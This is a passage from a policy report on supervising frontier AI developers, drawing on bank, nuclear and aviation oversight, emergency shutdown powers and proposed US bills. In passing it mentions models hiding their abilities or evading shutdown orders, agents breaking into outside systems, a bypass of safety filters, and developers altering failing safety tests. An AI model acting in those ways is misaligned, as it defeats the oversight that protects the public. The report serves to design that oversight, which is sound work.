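| A minor harm passes the thresholds | Add it to a regular review | 1 month |
| A known fault that the developer is already fixing | Check that new reports are declining | Monthly |

The two most urgent rules require no statistics. A ratio can show that a familiar harm has become more common, but a new kind of event has no code and no earlier cases to compare it with. Neither the RubyGems attack of May 2026 nor the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed that month would have changed a ratio. An official who had reports of both, and a duty to compare them within three days, would have had a fair chance of connecting them before the attack on Hugging Face.

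The rule about falling numbers exists because a drop can mean that a detector has broken or that the developer has made it less sensitive.

The screening work should be manageable. The drugs that Evans and colleagues studied produced about 11 signals each per year. If 20 widely used AI models produced signals at the same rate, officials would read about 210 a year and, at 17 per cent, investigate about 36. AI models may well produce more, since people use them for so many purposes, but a small team could handle several times that number. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of harm in an industry that already has a regulator through that regulator's existing system, with a cross-reference so that others can see them. For example, a report of a fault in a medical device would go to the FDA, and the AI regulator would still learn that the same model had failed elsewhere.

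The regulator should also set a deadline for closing each signal. The FDA had resolved 93 per cent of its signals that were at least three years old, but three years is longer than most AI models stay in use. Each inquiry should end in a written decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. When a company offers an innocent explanation, as Merck did with naproxen, officials and the company should agree at the start on what evidence would prove the explanation wrong and when that evidence is due. If the evidence doesn't arrive by that date, officials should treat the harm as real until somebody shows otherwise.

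## Examining companies from the inside

Reports and usage data can show a regulator that something has gone wrong. Officials have to examine the company itself to learn why, and whether the company already knew. Economists have measured some effects of such examinations on banks, but nobody can yet do the same for AI developers.

### A bank supervisor's year

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks. Every year, each team plans which risks to examine and then reviews how well it did.

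Supervisors spend most of their time reading. A large bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on its lines of business, risks and internal controls. They also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, give an example of their questions: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If a manager has no good answer, supervisors learn something that no standard form would have shown them.

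The Federal Reserve also runs targeted examinations, each covering one known or potential risk in depth. Examiners mostly check how the bank manages the risk. Until the early 1990s, examiners came about once a year and judged the bank's loans as they stood on that date, but financial products began to change too quickly for this to work. Examiners still go through the underlying data when a question is important enough or when they suspect that the bank's summaries are misleading.

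When examiners find a problem, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention", usually with a timetable. The bank proposes a plan to fix it, and the supervisors approve the plan and track progress. The confidential ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and the findings are generally confidential too. A bank that takes too long to fix the problem may face a public order, a fine or limits on its growth.

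### Why a yearly visit would miss too much

The more predictable an inspection is, the more easily a company can pass it without becoming any safer. A developer that knows what inspectors will ask for every March can prepare for those requests. A permanent team can ask for anything at any time, which makes this kind of preparation much harder.

A permanent team also learns how one company works. Frontier developers are large, secretive and quick to reorganise, and they don't fully understand their own products. An examiner who has spent two years with one of them knows which engineers to ask and which internal tests the staff take seriously.

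Developers also change too quickly for yearly inspections to be enough. An inspector who visited OpenAI in January 2026 and again in January 2027 would have missed the odd traffic in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Inspections timed to product launches would have missed them too.

Permanent teams are expensive, so governments use them only where accidents can do great damage and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight banks under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision. It has perhaps three to six developers at the frontier of AI. If many more companies reach the frontier, the regulator will have to keep permanent teams for the largest and visit the others less often.

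Banks and nuclear plants have accepted measures of danger, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. AI has nothing similar, which weakens the comparison. Supporters of supervision reply that this makes flexible judgement more useful than fixed rules. That is true, but good judgement comes from seeing many cases, and the first AI examiners will have seen very few. They should have to write down their reasons so that companies can challenge them and later examiners can learn from their mistakes.

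### Where the examiners should sit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where they have offices, walk through the buildings and watch the operators at work. This makes sense because much of what can go wrong is physical, such as a leaking pipe or a badly maintained pump.

Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are on site. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

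The OCC, which supervises US national banks, tends to station staff permanently in the largest ones, while British regulators tend not to. AI companies resemble banks in that examiners can read most of their logs and documents from anywhere. The main reason to visit is security. If a regulator kept its own copy of a model's weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from, so examiners should go to the developer's premises for any test that needs the weights. People are also more willing to mention a worry in a corridor than on a recorded call. A sensible compromise would be for examiners to visit every week but work from a government building, among colleagues who examine other companies.

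### What an AI examination would cover

*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, follows a developer called Unicorn AI through a year of supervision. Ten to twelve examiners work at the company permanently. They can read its test results and the records of its attempts to break its own safeguards and of who raised a concern with whom, but they have no say over research or products. Because they are there every day, they notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why.

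A separate government team tests the models. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and the testers then have 30 days to do their work. They bring their own tools and test a version without the usual safeguards, which could hide some of what the model can do. They find that its hacking ability exceeds a threshold, though Unicorn's own tests had put it just below. The lead examiner sends a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. In the meantime, Unicorn stops using the model internally, as its published safety framework requires.

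Having two teams makes sense because the examiners know one company well, while the testers see every developer's models and can compare them. But supporters of the idea wrote the scenario as an illustration, and everyone in it behaves well. A real developer might dispute the test or argue that its own framework meant something else.

The scenario's best idea is to check how much of its research Unicorn has automated. Every quarter the company reports the share of its computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the results that a person reviews. The examiners submit their own estimates, and a large difference leads to questions. The check works only if the examiners don't take their numbers from the company's dashboard.

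In the rest of an examination, too, examiners can read a great deal, but they should test at least one thing for themselves in each area. The table lists suggested tests.

| Area | What examiners read and ask about | What they test themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | A list of every model running, including unreleased ones, with its tools and permissions | Pick agents at random and compare their real permissions with the list |
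| Safety evaluations | Full results, including abandoned tests, and who decided what they meant | Repeat a surprising result, using a version that doesn't refuse requests |
| Monitoring | Alerts that staff closed without action, and the reasoning that models wrote out as they worked | Plant a harmless suspicious event and time the response |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and who has recently gained access | Try to copy a dummy file from where the weights are stored |
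| Decisions | Minutes, objections and changes to the safety framework | Interview the people who objected, without their managers |
| Automated research | How much work agents do, and how much of it people review | Check whether reviewers opened the work they approved |

The team has to rely on samples, because twelve examiners at a company of 5,000 people would be outnumbered by more than 400 to one. Small samples are often enough for these tests. If reviewers never opened 5 per cent of the work they approved, a random check of 60 items would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those unopened items. The examiners also depend on the company to tell them where to look. Banks must keep business conversations on company systems so that supervisors can read them later. AI developers could face the same rule, though it would not capture conversations held in person.

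Examiners will rarely need the details of a developer's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets. But they may need training data, for example to check whether someone has planted harmful examples in it.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give much of this access to the private assessors that the largest developers must hire. A developer would have to give its assessor access to unredacted documents, systems, staff and anything else the assessor reasonably needs, and the assessment would cover internal use. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The assessor would have to report any material limit on its access, and refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

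The auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks would get worse terms, because the developer could forbid them to take notes or make copies. Without either, an auditor would struggle to prove months later what a document had said.

After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it will do about the recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the government would receive the result within 30 days of the original report. The Under Secretary for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to repeat a test or check a fix. Officials could also ask for the assessor's unredacted report and supporting materials, but only the assessor would have the right to question staff and inspect systems. If the assessor missed something, officials would have little chance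 of noticing. Even a small team of their own, with the same access as the assessor, would give them a much better chance.

### What closer supervision did to banks

Regulators pay most attention to the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Three studies found ways around this problem.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's district boundaries to study bank supervision. The boundaries of the twelve districts date from 1913, and Federal Reserve staff in each district concentrate on the largest banks there. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A medium-sized bank can therefore get a lot of attention in one district and little in another. Examiners' time records showed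 that they spent more than twice as many hours on the largest banks in each district as those banks' size, complexity and condition would predict.

Hirtle and colleagues matched the largest banks in each district, which got more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had about 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans in proportion to their lending, and their earnings were less volatile. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns. The banks that got more attention were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

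The study can't show which part of supervision made the difference, and the banks at the top of a district may have had other advantages, such as weaker competition. It also excluded the very largest banks because there were no similar banks to match them with. Those banks have big permanent teams of supervisors, so the study provides the least evidence about the kind of supervision that people propose for AI.

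Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied the effects of a sharp drop in supervision. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders, also called thrifts) in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas politicians had wanted the move for decades, and it was unrelated to the lenders' condition. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors were left for almost 500 thrifts. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent, and many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day.

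Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in riskier property lending had risen about 7 percentage points more at the unsupervised thrifts than at the others. The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. In early 1986 other districts sent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive supervision, and the extra risk-taking stopped. The local economy is unlikely to explain the difference, because commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar pattern.

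During this period, the thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere. Without accounting tricks, it would have fallen by about 1 point. The thrifts became more dangerous while their official figures improved, which is strong evidence against relying on standard filings.

By a rough calculation, the loss of supervision led to about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. That is about $146 million for each employee who resigned, far more than better relocation packages would have cost.

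The third study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), tested whether it matters who examines a bank. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's health. The study compared the ratings that the two gave to the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising them more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures.

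Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, which seems to contradict the first study. Timing probably explains the difference. A strict examiner makes a bank report losses it already has, so its figures get worse in the following months. Hirtle and colleagues studied banks that had received more attention for years, and these had fewer bad loans to report.

Stricter supervision does not necessarily reduce lending either. *The death of a regulator* found that banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent after the closure of the national thrift regulator moved them to stricter supervisors.

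Many of these researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. The thrift study is the most convincing, because the change it examined was sudden and happened for reasons unrelated to risk. But all three studies depend on measures of failure, such as bad loans, that AI lacks, so an AI supervisor may not know for years whether its work has made anything safer.

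### Problems found but not fixed

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, that was about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 supervisors had criticised the bank's plans for coping with sudden withdrawals. In May 2022 they criticised its board, its risk management and its internal audit. They then spent months preparing an agreement that would oblige the bank to improve. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank failed before supervisors had delivered the agreement.

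The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. When its own model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions. An AI developer could do much the same by changing a safety test that its model was about to fail, so examiners need the earlier versions of tests as well as the current ones.

The Federal Reserve's review blamed slow follow-up, among other things. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Critics of the supervisors think they raised too many issues about process and paid too little attention to the bonds. Both explanations are plausible, and a bank's board may not know where to start on a list of 31 findings. An AI supervisor should therefore rank its findings and say in advance what will happen if the company misses the deadline for the most serious ones.

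### Checks by the manufacturer

Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA relied on Boeing to check its own aircraft. A unit of Boeing engineers approves much of the company's work on the agency's behalf, because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, the company made this software considerably more powerful, but important FAA officials either didn't know about the change or didn't understand what it meant. In both 737 MAX crashes, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered the software. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the engineers who act on its behalf and barred companies from pressuring them.

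AI supervisors will face the same shortage of expertise and will have to let developers' engineers explain their own systems. But supervisors should themselves run the tests that determine whether a critical safeguard works. They should also require developers to report any change that makes a system more powerful after the examination, because otherwise their approval may apply to a version that no longer exists.

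### Lighter supervision since 2025

American bank supervisors have since moved towards lighter supervision. In an October 2025 memo, the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and "not become distracted" by too much attention to processes and paperwork (Fortune, 2025). Examiners can no longer issue vague findings and must close a finding as soon as the bank fixes the problem, according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. PYMNTS's *Fed Pivots Supervision Toward Core Financial Stability* cites a February 2026 Reuters report that the Federal Reserve would review existing findings and turn some into non-binding observations.

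A new version of the principles followed in April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) explains that enforcement over unsafe practices now requires an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm. If a bank finds a problem itself, examiners will normally treat it as an observation. They will ordinarily rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

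Some of this is sensible, because vague findings help nobody and lenient treatment of problems that a bank finds on its own gives it a reason to look for them. But supervisors had criticised Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit, among other things, so examiners should test an audit department before they trust it. The memo also tells examiners to rely as far as possible on state examiners' work in the years when states examine a bank, but Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

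The new enforcement standard would suit AI badly. A bank examiner can estimate the loss from a bad loan, but most of what an examiner can find before an AI system causes an accident is poor process, such as an alert nobody followed up. The unexplained traffic at OpenAI in May 2026 would probably not have met a test of abnormally high probability, and a supervisor that needed better evidence could not have acted until July.

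The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing. It took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the two alternating weeks, so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching production. This delegation is more cautious because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing passes with those its own inspectors pass.

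### How examiners come to side with the company

Regulatory capture is a greater danger for supervision than for most kinds of regulation. Examiners have a lot of discretion and use it mostly in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell leniency from good judgement.

Material incentives can lead to capture, since an examiner who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. This incentive would be strong in AI, where developers pay far more than governments. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this "revolving door" explained why state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, and found no support for it. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff, which suggests that they worried about the local economy and had too few resources to be strict. An AI supervisor could feel similar pressure from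 a government that sees the country's AI developers as national champions.

The other route is cultural. People who work with a company every day may come to see its problems the way its staff do, especially if those staff are brilliant and prestigious. Most of the evidence for this comes from individual cases. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for an internal report on what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Many described a culture in which people were afraid to speak up and deferred too readily to the banks.

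A case at the FAA seems to have involved both routes. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let the planes keep flying, although the agency's rules required Southwest to ground them until it had done the checks. The airline's contact with the FAA was a former inspector who had worked for that supervisor. Two other inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress. FAA inspectors must now wait two years before they can represent an airline they used to oversee.

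Wills lists waiting periods of this kind among the remedies in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Wills would also move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, have other organisations review their work, and appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Another remedy is to examine one issue at several companies at once. Bank supervisors did more of this after 2008, mainly to find risks that banks shared, but it also makes a team that is more lenient than the others easy to spot.

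These remedies have drawbacks. Each time an examiner moves to another company, the regulator loses some of the knowledge that justified a permanent team. If only a third of the team moves each year, the other two-thirds will always have at least a year's experience at the company. A long waiting period will put off some of the best recruits, who may want to return to industry. Paying examiners through the waiting period would help, and would cost little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent.

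A second team helps most if it works at the same time as the first. State and federal examiners both oversaw the same banks every period until the 1990s, when they began to alternate. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient after the change. When regulators take turns, the more lenient one can undo the other's work. An AI regulator could instead have two teams rate the same company separately and require them to explain any difference.

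Publishing findings would let outsiders judge the examiners as well as the companies. Bank supervisors have good reason to keep ratings secret, because news of a bad one could start a run that destroys the bank, but AI developers have no depositors and so don't face this risk. The regulator would have to withhold findings that would help attackers until the developer had fixed the weakness, but it could publish the number of open findings at each company, how serious they are and how many are overdue. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers to publish a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. The drawback is that staff may speak less freely if they expect what they say to be published.

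Supporters of supervision concede that capture is a serious risk but argue that weaker forms of oversight leave the regulator ignorant. A regulator that relies on published reports has fewer ties to the industry, but it has to believe most of what companies tell it. The southern thrifts support this argument, since they took more risks when nobody was watching and hid it in their reports. But a captured examiner can give the public false confidence, which an absent one can't. The regulator's managers should therefore occasionally send in people who have never worked with the company to repeat a recent examination without seeing the first team's conclusions.

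## Intervening while a system is running

When examiners find a dangerous fault, they need a way to make the company deal with it. If the system is already hurting people, it may have to stop before anyone knows the cause. Most harmful AI systems have so far kept running. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reports of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Mumtaz and colleagues found stops in more than half of the incidents they studied, but they left out malicious misuse and counted it as a stop when a company removed a system after the harm was done.

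Perez also asked what was missing when someone could have stopped a system but nobody did. It was mostly the legal authority to act in cases of economic harm and false information, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. A law that lets officials order a shutdown will therefore do little about agents unless companies also have to build an off switch and keep it working.

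### From a question to a prosecution

The table ranks a regulator's possible powers by how forceful they are and suggests rules for each. Few governments have written such rules. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

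| Power | Evidence needed | Who decides | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | A reason for asking | Any examiner | Until the company answers | To a judge, for customers' records |
| Guidance | A concern | Lead examiner | Until officials change it | None, since the company may refuse |
| Finding with a deadline | A documented fault | Lead examiner | Until the fix passes a test | To a panel outside the team |
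| Usage limit | Harm growing faster than the company can monitor it | Head of supervision | 30 days, renewable | To the panel, then a court |
| Disabling a tool or feature | A link between the tool and the harm | Head of supervision | Until fixed, with a review every 30 days | To the panel, then a court |
| Return to an earlier version | The new version does worse on the same test | Head of supervision | Until the new version passes | To the panel, then a court |
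| Suspension | Credible evidence of severe harm that milder steps would not prevent | Head of the regulator, in writing | 14 days, then 90 after a fuller finding | Independent review within days, then a court |
| Withdrawal | Proof, after a hearing, that no available fix is good enough | The regulator's board | No end date, but the company may reapply | Full court review |
| Fine | Proof of a violation | Regulator or court | One payment, or daily until the company complies | To a court |
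| Criminal penalty | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Prosecutor and criminal court | The sentence | Criminal appeal |

Suppose a bank's assistant starts sending payments to the wrong accounts. Officials could ask for its logs, cap payments at $100, turn off the payment tool, or have the developer restore last week's version of the model. If one customer in 50 uses the assistant for payments, turning off the tool leaves the other 49 unaffected. Suspending the model would cut off all 50, along with the customers of every other company that uses it. But officials should be free to start with a suspension if the danger is serious enough, since trying each milder step first could take months.

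A request from an official who can block a company's next release isn't really optional, even if it is issued as guidance that the company may formally ignore. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest in June 2026 after such a request, and it had no order to appeal. Officials should put these requests in writing and state that refusing carries no penalty.

The evidence an official needs before intervening should depend on the cost of the intervention as well as the possible harm. Suppose suspending a model would cost its users $20 million a day, and the model would do $1 billion of harm a day if it were dangerous. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 per cent. If the possible harm is only $50 million a day, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. But if turning off one tool would prevent that same $50 million of harm at a cost of $1 million a day, the threshold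 falls back to 2 per cent. Officials who can take milder steps can therefore act on much weaker evidence than officials who can only shut a model down.

### What the laws and bills allow

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would cover models in development and internal use as well as those on the market. The Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing, but could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. Developers would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time.

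A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time. Each order must include the conditions for ending it, and if the developer asks for its removal, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

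The threshold may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be a year away. A court might well read it more strictly.

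Below that scale, officials could do very little. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events". The Secretary could impose a mild remedy, such as restricting one use or one group of users, but only in response to an extreme danger. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, nobody could order a developer to cut off its agents' network access unless the model also posed a risk of catastrophe.

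The developer's right of appeal is also weak at first. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except to decide whether the law is constitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose 45 days of business without a judge looking at the evidence.

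Aviation has a quicker check on emergency powers. When the FAA revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the revocation takes effect at once. The holder then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. An AI law could copy this process, though the reviewers would need security clearances and their own technical staff.

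The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two House members introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let officials act on smaller harms. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers including ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

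The bill would also give officials some options between asking questions and suspending a system. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), officials could slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do this and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

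But the bill would cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such systems, so a laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* adds that companies would have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, which is oddly long for a bill about emergencies.

Anthropic prefers that the government go through the courts to block a model. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, describes another court-based approach in the June draft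 of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, which would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a judge to block a model that a licensed assessor found too dangerous.

A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, so delay is a smaller problem than proof. In the first hours, officials may have only a strange pattern and two possible explanations for it, which could justify a short pause but would hardly prove an imminent catastrophe. It would be better to let officials act first and require a judge's approval within a few days.

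The European Union already has powers to restrict, withdraw and recall AI, adapted from its rules for ordinary products. If a toaster turns out to be a fire risk, a national market surveillance authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall gets the toasters back from customers. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order, but it can skip this in urgent cases. It also alerts other EU countries so that the toaster doesn't stay on sale there.

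Under the EU's AI Act, recalling an AI system can mean disabling it for the people who already use it. A national authority can give the company up to 15 working days to act and can then restrict the system. If neither the European Commission nor another EU country objects within three months, the restriction stands and the other countries must follow it. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

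Unlike the American bills, the AI Act lets officials intervene without waiting for an emergency, but they may be slow to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that splitting responsibility between national authorities and the Commission could delay action against agents, and that officials who check only occasionally lack suitable tools for intervening in what an agent is doing.

| Text | Danger required | Who decides | Status |
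|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
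| EU AI Act | Serious systemic risk for general-purpose models, lesser risks to health, safety or rights for other systems | European Commission or national authorities | In force since August 2026 for general-purpose models |

The American bills have made little progress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

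### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, which went on public sale on 9 June, was the same model with filters that redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

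On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either version. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The company then trained a new filter that blocked the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Thomas attributes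 the end of the restrictions to informal negotiations.

The order got a fault fixed quickly, which is the best argument for having such a power. But export controls were a poor tool. They separate people by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. Anthropic also had to guess what evidence would satisfy the government. If its account of the other public models was right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm. Outsiders can't check this because the directive is unpublished.

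With a purpose-built law, officials could have ordered the repair directly. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow an order that restricts a model only while a particular safeguard is missing. Anthropic could then have switched off answers about cybersecurity, for example, and kept the rest of Fable 5 running while it trained the new filter.

The bill would have improved due process less than one might expect. A single provisional order could have covered all 19 days, so Anthropic might have got a hearing at the Commerce Department but not one before a judge. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would have received a copy of the provisional order within three days.

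### Triggers fixed in advance

Officials often hesitate to act against a company even when they have the power. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open, and the lenders' losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with rules called prompt corrective action, which tie specific consequences to a bank's level of capital, which absorbs its losses.

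One of the ratios in the rules compares a bank's capital with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A bank with $1 billion in assets on this measure needs $100 million of capital to be in the top category. If its capital falls below $80 million, it must limit its growth and, normally within 45 days, submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Below $60 million, supervisors must go further, for example by making it raise money or replace its managers. If a separate measure of its equity falls to 2 per cent of total assets, they must generally close it or take control within 90 days, unless they record why another course would be better.

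Fixed triggers protect supervisors from pressure, because an official can tell a chief executive or senator that the law leaves no choice. They also give banks an early reason to raise capital. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital gives late warning, because a bank can be in serious trouble before it records the losses. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed.

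AI has no measure as widely accepted as capital, so a regulator would have to use several cruder ones. The numbers in the table are only starting points.

| Trigger | Automatic consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The safety filter catches less than 85 per cent of the regulator's test requests | Only verified customers may use the model on that subject | The developer may tune the filter to the tests |
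| A serious finding is 30 days overdue | The developer may not release a more capable model | Examiners may avoid calling findings serious |
| An agent breaks into an outside system | Agents of that kind lose network access until the developer finds the cause | The developer may stop looking for break-ins |
| A shutdown drill takes more than ten minutes | The developer may run only half as many agents until it passes | A planned drill is easier than a real emergency |
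| Agents' action logs have a gap of more than a day | Agents may read information but not make payments or change outside systems | A harmless fault can cause the gap |

A trigger can also go off by chance. If a filter really catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests, a test with 100 requests has about a 4 per cent chance of scoring below 85 per cent. With weekly tests, the developer would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A test with 1,000 requests would almost never give a false alarm, and it wouldn't cost much more because software can send the requests.

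Officials should be able to override a trigger, as bank supervisors can, but only with written reasons that the regulator later publishes. The triggers set a minimum response. Officials also need discretion to act on dangers the triggers don't cover, because a developer could meet every threshold and still be running a dangerous system.

### From first harm to shutdown

How quickly a regulator stops a system depends on how long four steps take: someone notices the harm, someone reports it, officials decide what to do, and the company carries out the decision. The table compares two invented cases, an agent that steals $10,000 a minute from bank accounts and an assistant whose subtly wrong financial advice costs its users $1 million a day.

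| Step | Agent that steals money | Assistant that gives bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| First harm to detection | 30 minutes | 240 days |
| Detection to report | 72 hours | 3 days |
| Report to decision | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Decision to shutdown | 90 minutes | 1 day |
| Total time | 98 hours | 258 days |
| Total harm | $58.8 million | $258 million |

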